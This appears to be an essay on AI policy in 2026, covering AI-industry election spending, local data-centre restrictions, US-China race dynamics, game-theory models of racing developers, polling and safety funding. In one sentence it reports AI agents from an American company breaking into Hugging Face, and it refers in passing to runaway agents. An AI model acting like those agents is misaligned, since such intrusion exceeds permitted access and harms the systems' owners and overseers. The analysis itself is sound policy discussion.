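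Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies. Its best-known victory came before the breach, in a June primary, when it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First had spent $15 million to help him. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, two committees allied with Leading the Future spent that combined sum in November on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina.

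Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some took the result as a mandate to control the industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Senator Ed Markey promised a flood of subpoenas and Representative Greg Casar spoke of protecting jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". But Mehr News' *انتخابات اخیر آمریکا و آینده هوش مصنوعی*, drawing on the Associated Press, attributes the result mainly to prices, the war with Iran and Trump's performance. Many of the AI groups' advertisements didn't mention AI. The elections gave power to people who want to regulate AI, but most voters were not choosing between AI policies.

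They came closest to doing so in local votes on data centres. The vast majority of the proposed restrictions passed, 21 of them in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some banned new data centres or suspended their construction, while others required approval or changed zoning rules. These measures are binding, unlike the White House accord. They may slow the growth of computing power a little, but they do not require anyone to test a model or contain an agent, and companies can build elsewhere. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, defends the right of towns to refuse data centres but argues against the national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

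Binding rules on AI developers themselves have come mostly from the states. Two of the new members of the House, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, wrote major AI laws as state legislators. They will arrive during a dispute over whether Congress should replace such laws with a single national system, as Trump and Leading the Future want. The Senate voted almost unanimously in 2025 against barring states from regulating AI, and the new Congress is likely to be at least as reluctant to do so.

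Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, goes further than most of his colleagues. He wants to ban the development of superintelligence and create a federal department to regulate AI. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

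## Whether attention to AI will feed a race or pay for protection

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will face demands both to restrain AI developers, as many of its new members want, and to keep the United States ahead of China, as the president's Super Intelligence Force is supposed to do. In 1957 the demand to catch up prevailed because people who wanted missiles, prestige or better schools could all support it, and whether it prevails again depends on how similar AI is to rockets.

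### The case that AI will repeat Sputnik

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026 three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. It also found that 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The United States has far more chips and private investment, so the belief in a Chinese lead resembles the missile gap. That belief could likewise feed a race, because politicians can win votes by promising to close a gap that does not exist.

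A lead in AI is easy to report because newspapers can print two models' test scores side by side, as they once printed the weights of two satellites.

Some companies also profit from speed, and rivalry with China helps them argue for it. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He thinks that once officials treat AI leadership as a national security matter, the argument against serious regulation becomes almost irresistible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Both exaggerate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters had defended it as a way to beat China.

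But the argument has persuaded the president. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. It would have let developers submit advanced models for federal review before releasing them. Trump postponed it, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

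Safety advocates have an older worry, that their warnings attract competitors. Some people who hear that AI could become powerful enough to endanger humanity will want to build it because of that power. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped DeepMind find investors. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and DeepMind might have found the money anyway, but he runs OpenAI and was in a position to know.

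### The case that it will not

Americans in 1957 feared Soviet rockets, and building American ones was at least a plausible response. With AI, much of the danger comes from the technology that the race would produce. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and a larger American lead would not have stopped them. A country could win a race to superintelligence and find that it cannot control what it has built, a risk that the race to the Moon did not carry.

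AI safety also has researchers who could use new money quickly. By 2026 Britain and the United States had government institutes that tested AI models, and outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958, by contrast, had very little research on detecting nuclear tests to draw on.

AI developers have asked for a slower pace, whereas von Braun spent October 1957 begging for permission to launch. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Hassabis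 and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

People who expect a repeat can reply that the developers' offers are conditional. Amodei said in January that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". According to Ferguson, Anthropic called in May for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Seeking a lead is consistent with being willing to pause, because a developer with a long lead risks less by pausing. But a government could easily accept the advice about the lead and ignore the advice about pausing. Critics also suspect that rules for slowing down would protect the profits of the companies that are already ahead.

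Fear of AI can even become a reason to build it faster, because people who trust only their own side to be careful will want that side to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to become dangerous and concluded that the United States should build it first.

Those who expect attention to lead to protection can point out that OpenAI's caution went beyond words, since its pauses in the summer of 2026 put it at a disadvantage to competitors that could keep working. The worry that publicity will attract new developers also has less force than it did ten years ago, because most people with the money and skill to build a leading AI system have heard of the opportunity by now. Another year of headlines about runaway agents is unlikely to add many more, and it may well draw in new regulators.

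### A model of a race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford three years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, models how competition could make AI developers less careful. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

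After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

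The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If µ is small, the teams are close in ability and the most reckless one can beat the rest, but if µ is large, a weak team will usually lose even if it takes no precautions.

Suppose two teams are competing, with enmity and µ both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. Now one team considers lowering its safety by 0.01.

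- The change raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1 percent risk of disaster. That costs it 0.005.

The gain is twice the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and the other team does the same for the same reason. As both become less safe, more of their victories end in disaster, so winning is worth less. When safety has fallen to 0.5, a team making another small cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so neither has a reason to cut further. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

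The race now ends in disaster half the time. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained an advantage, but each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

When the teams know nothing about their capabilities, they choose a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the example, the safety level rises to 1 and the risk disappears. The table gives the probability of disaster calculated from the formulas in the paper.

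| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Every one of these races becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only the precautions it can without losing its lead. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead over the second team, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

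Nobody has measured µ or enmity for real developers, so these numbers are not forecasts. They also depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that there is one finish line, and that the winner takes everything. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In the model, teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. If real developers underestimate the danger, publicity could make them more careful, an effect the model leaves out.

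The model still helps to distinguish alarm about a rival, like the alarm over Sputnik, from alarm about the technology. The first kind raises enmity, which increases risk in this model, but the second need not raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would lower enmity or reduce the number of teams.

### When developers can see each other stop

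The model covers only what teams know about one another's strength, so it is not a general argument for secrecy. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each improve their technology until they decide to stop for good, and each can see when the other stops. Further progress raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever.

Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's future profits by 10 percent. If its rival stands still, the firm will continue only while the added risk of disaster is below roughly 10 percent. If each firm can see at once what the other does, the race will end no later than when the risk reaches that level, because either firm can then stop safely, knowing that the other will then want to stop too.

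If firms are slow to learn what their rivals have done, the firm that stops first falls behind before its rival responds. Both may then race until there is a disaster, even though both would have preferred to stop. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop.

In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh let the firms slow down and speed up again, and add safety research that advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when AI is ahead of safety. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year at full speed, and safety advances half as fast as AI can. Firms that wait for safety give up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. By the paper's formula, both firms are better off waiting together if racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than 10 percent a year.

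This shared interest does not guarantee restraint, because either firm might still be tempted to break away. The economists find that when the risk is low, the firms race, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a good reason to fund it. But racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide a new AI model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. On this evidence, money for safety research would do more good if developers also had to reveal what they were building.

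Both papers assume that firms care only about their profits. The harm from a disaster that killed people would far exceed those profits, so the public would want the firms to stop sooner than they would choose to.

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes the other country more likely to race. If they are right, a country might serve its own interests better by holding back.

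Much of this dispute is about how dangerous AI is. If the risk is small, the prisoner's dilemma is a fair description and a government will find it hard to resist racing, but if the risk is large, each side would rather stop as long as the other does. Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Launching a satellite in 1957 posed almost no danger to the country that launched it, so neither side had a reason to stop out of fear of its own rockets.

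### Whether talk of a race changes people's minds

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race on the American public in a survey published in 2019. The survey sampled 2,000 people, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which housed their research centre, GovAI. All respondents read that leading analysts believed a US-China arms race was beginning. Some also read one of three short, randomly assigned news articles, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

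| Article | Person quoted | Effect on support for more military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% |
| An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity | Stephen Hawking | Little |

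None of the articles did much to change support for cooperation with China. GovAI does not say in its account what the 27 percent is a percentage of, so we can't assume that 27 in every 100 people changed their minds. Oddly, Musk's warning had an effect and Hawking's similar warning did not. Readers may have responded to the speaker, or the difference may be partly chance.

The experiment could not show what talk of a race does by itself, because even the participants who read no article had read that a race was beginning. Once people had read this, a patriotic appeal for more spending had little additional effect. Most respondents weakly supported both more military AI and more cooperation, without seeing a choice between them, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (-0.05).

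A newer experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested preferences for different kinds of regulation in seven countries, including the United States and China. It was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people imaginary policies with randomly varied features, then work out which features attract support. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The researchers varied the rules but not the story about a rival, so their results cannot show whether people would give up safety to beat one.

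In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research put that choice to voters more directly, asking 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority would, but does not give its size. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In another of the firm's surveys a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

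Two other surveys fit this pattern. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and the researchers concluded that opinion broadly matched the White House's picture of a race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which more people supported safeguards on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. A campaign for artists and musicians who want such safeguards paid for that poll, so its result deserves some caution.

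Together, these surveys suggest that American voters want both a lead in AI and safety, and that most would choose safety if they could have only one. The surveys are weaker evidence of what Congress will do. In 1957 politicians acted on a panic that most of the public did not share, and in 2026 they could again hear more from companies and officials than from voters.

### How much money each side has

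Companies are spending heavily on AI, mostly to build and run data centres. Ferguson examines whether the boom could end in a crash, using a scenario in which Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle spend $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years, or $800 billion to $1.8 trillion a year. These figures are not a forecast. Private investment in American AI companies was $286 billion in 2025.

The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson notes is less than a leading company may pay one senior researcher. Private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 28,000 times as large. By comparison, in 1963 the government spent at least 49 times as much on NASA and missiles as on detecting nuclear tests and on the disarmament agency. But the $10 million leaves out most AI safety research, which companies, universities and non-profit groups do.

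Counting people gives a fairer comparison. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. If each cost $300,000 a year, a guess that includes the computing they use, the total would be $330 million. For every dollar spent on these people, investors would have put about $870 into American AI companies. The ratio would still be in the hundreds if each person cost twice as much.

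Even this comparison is not like for like:

- A data centre is a long-lasting asset, whereas salaries pay for one year of work.
- Most of a data centre's chips serve paying customers and do not make AI more advanced.
- Companies need the same chips for safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and a count of researchers misses that cost.
- Some work belongs in both columns. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell.

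Even after large corrections, far more money would go to building AI than to making it safe. But safety research does not need to match spending on data centres, just as ARPA did not need NASA's budget to buy seismographs. Knowing which safety problems remain unsolved because nobody has paid for the work would be more useful than these ratios. The federal testing centre's difficulty in recruiting staff is clearer evidence of a funding shortage than any of them.

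### What two readings of arms-race history recommend

Rendall and colleagues use the nuclear arms race mainly as a warning. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon with AI, since most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and both superpowers have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

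Rendall and colleagues also take lessons from arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. They expect plans for an international AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles. They have more hope for shared safety research. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviets about permissive action links, locks that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States had good reason to help the Soviets avoid one.

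Rivalry did not prevent the use of locks on nuclear weapons, and the locks were worth having whichever country was ahead. Similar protection may be harder to achieve with AI, because a better way to control an AI system could help a rival build a more useful one, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful. The United States could more safely share tests for dangerous behaviour than methods for training new models.

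Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already racing, but Rendall and colleagues doubt it. He compares the American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that China has reason to fear a cyber-attack from a stronger rival and might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, before its position gets worse. On this view, a longer American lead could make war more likely, although most people who want the lead expect it to make the United States safer.

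He therefore wants the two governments to negotiate an agreement, like the nuclear nonproliferation treaty of the late 1960s, to stop the most dangerous models from spreading. He compares the current competition among AI companies in the United States to a war among Mafia families, and wants them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson's argument is weakest on timing. He says the Soviets would not discuss limits on their arsenals until they had caught up, but he thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. China could draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In 1958 Eisenhower's scientists favoured a test ban partly because it would preserve an American lead, which gave the Soviets a reason to refuse. China would have a similar reason to reject limits that kept it in second place. The 1963 treaty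 is more encouraging, since the Soviets signed it while they were far behind in long-range missiles. But it restricted where they could test weapons, not how many they could build.

### Where the Sputnik comparison breaks down

Congress paid for the surge after Sputnik, but investors and companies pay for most of the surge in AI. The AI race could therefore continue even if public alarm faded. Investors will want a return, however, and Ferguson estimates that $9 trillion of spending would require about $2.7 trillion in revenue a year, which he calls ambitious. A shortage of customers could slow AI more abruptly than Congress slowed NASA.

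Private money also changes what public attention can achieve. In 1957 attention led the government to fund rockets that Eisenhower would not otherwise have hurried. Companies already have strong reasons to build AI as fast as they can, so more attention may not speed them up much. It could help safety research much more, because that work has fewer paying customers. Public attention can also slow construction. In 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion, according to figures that Ferguson cites. A government that feared China could still speed up construction by overriding local objections or finding more electricity.

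Two governments competed in space, but many organisations are developing AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries. Few of them can afford the largest models, and Ferguson estimates that there are about five serious competitors, and at most a dozen. Even that number makes an agreement difficult, because the least cautious developer may cause a disaster that affects everyone. The test ban of 1963 reduced fallout even though France and China did not sign, but an agreement to delay superintelligence could fail completely if one capable developer refused to join.

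Unlike the race to the Moon, the AI race has no finish that everyone would recognise. Some people think AGI has already arrived, while others expect it to take decades. This may make the race less desperate than the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, since a developer that loses one round can try again and has less reason to take extreme risks to be first. It also means that politicians will have no equivalent of the Moon landing after which they can declare victory and stop paying. NASA's share of the budget fell once the United States had nearly reached the Moon, but AI developers can always point to a more powerful system that a rival might build next.

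Verification is harder too. In 1961 an analyst could count missile sites in a satellite photograph, but Rendall and colleagues call AI "a technology that escapes easy counting". Although a large data centre is visible from orbit, a photograph does not show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make even a complete count of data centres less useful.

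The problem has a precedent in the test ban. ARPA began work on seismographs about three years before governments agreed on a treaty. The computer scientists who signed the September 2026 letter asked for similar public support for the tools that an agreement on AI would need.
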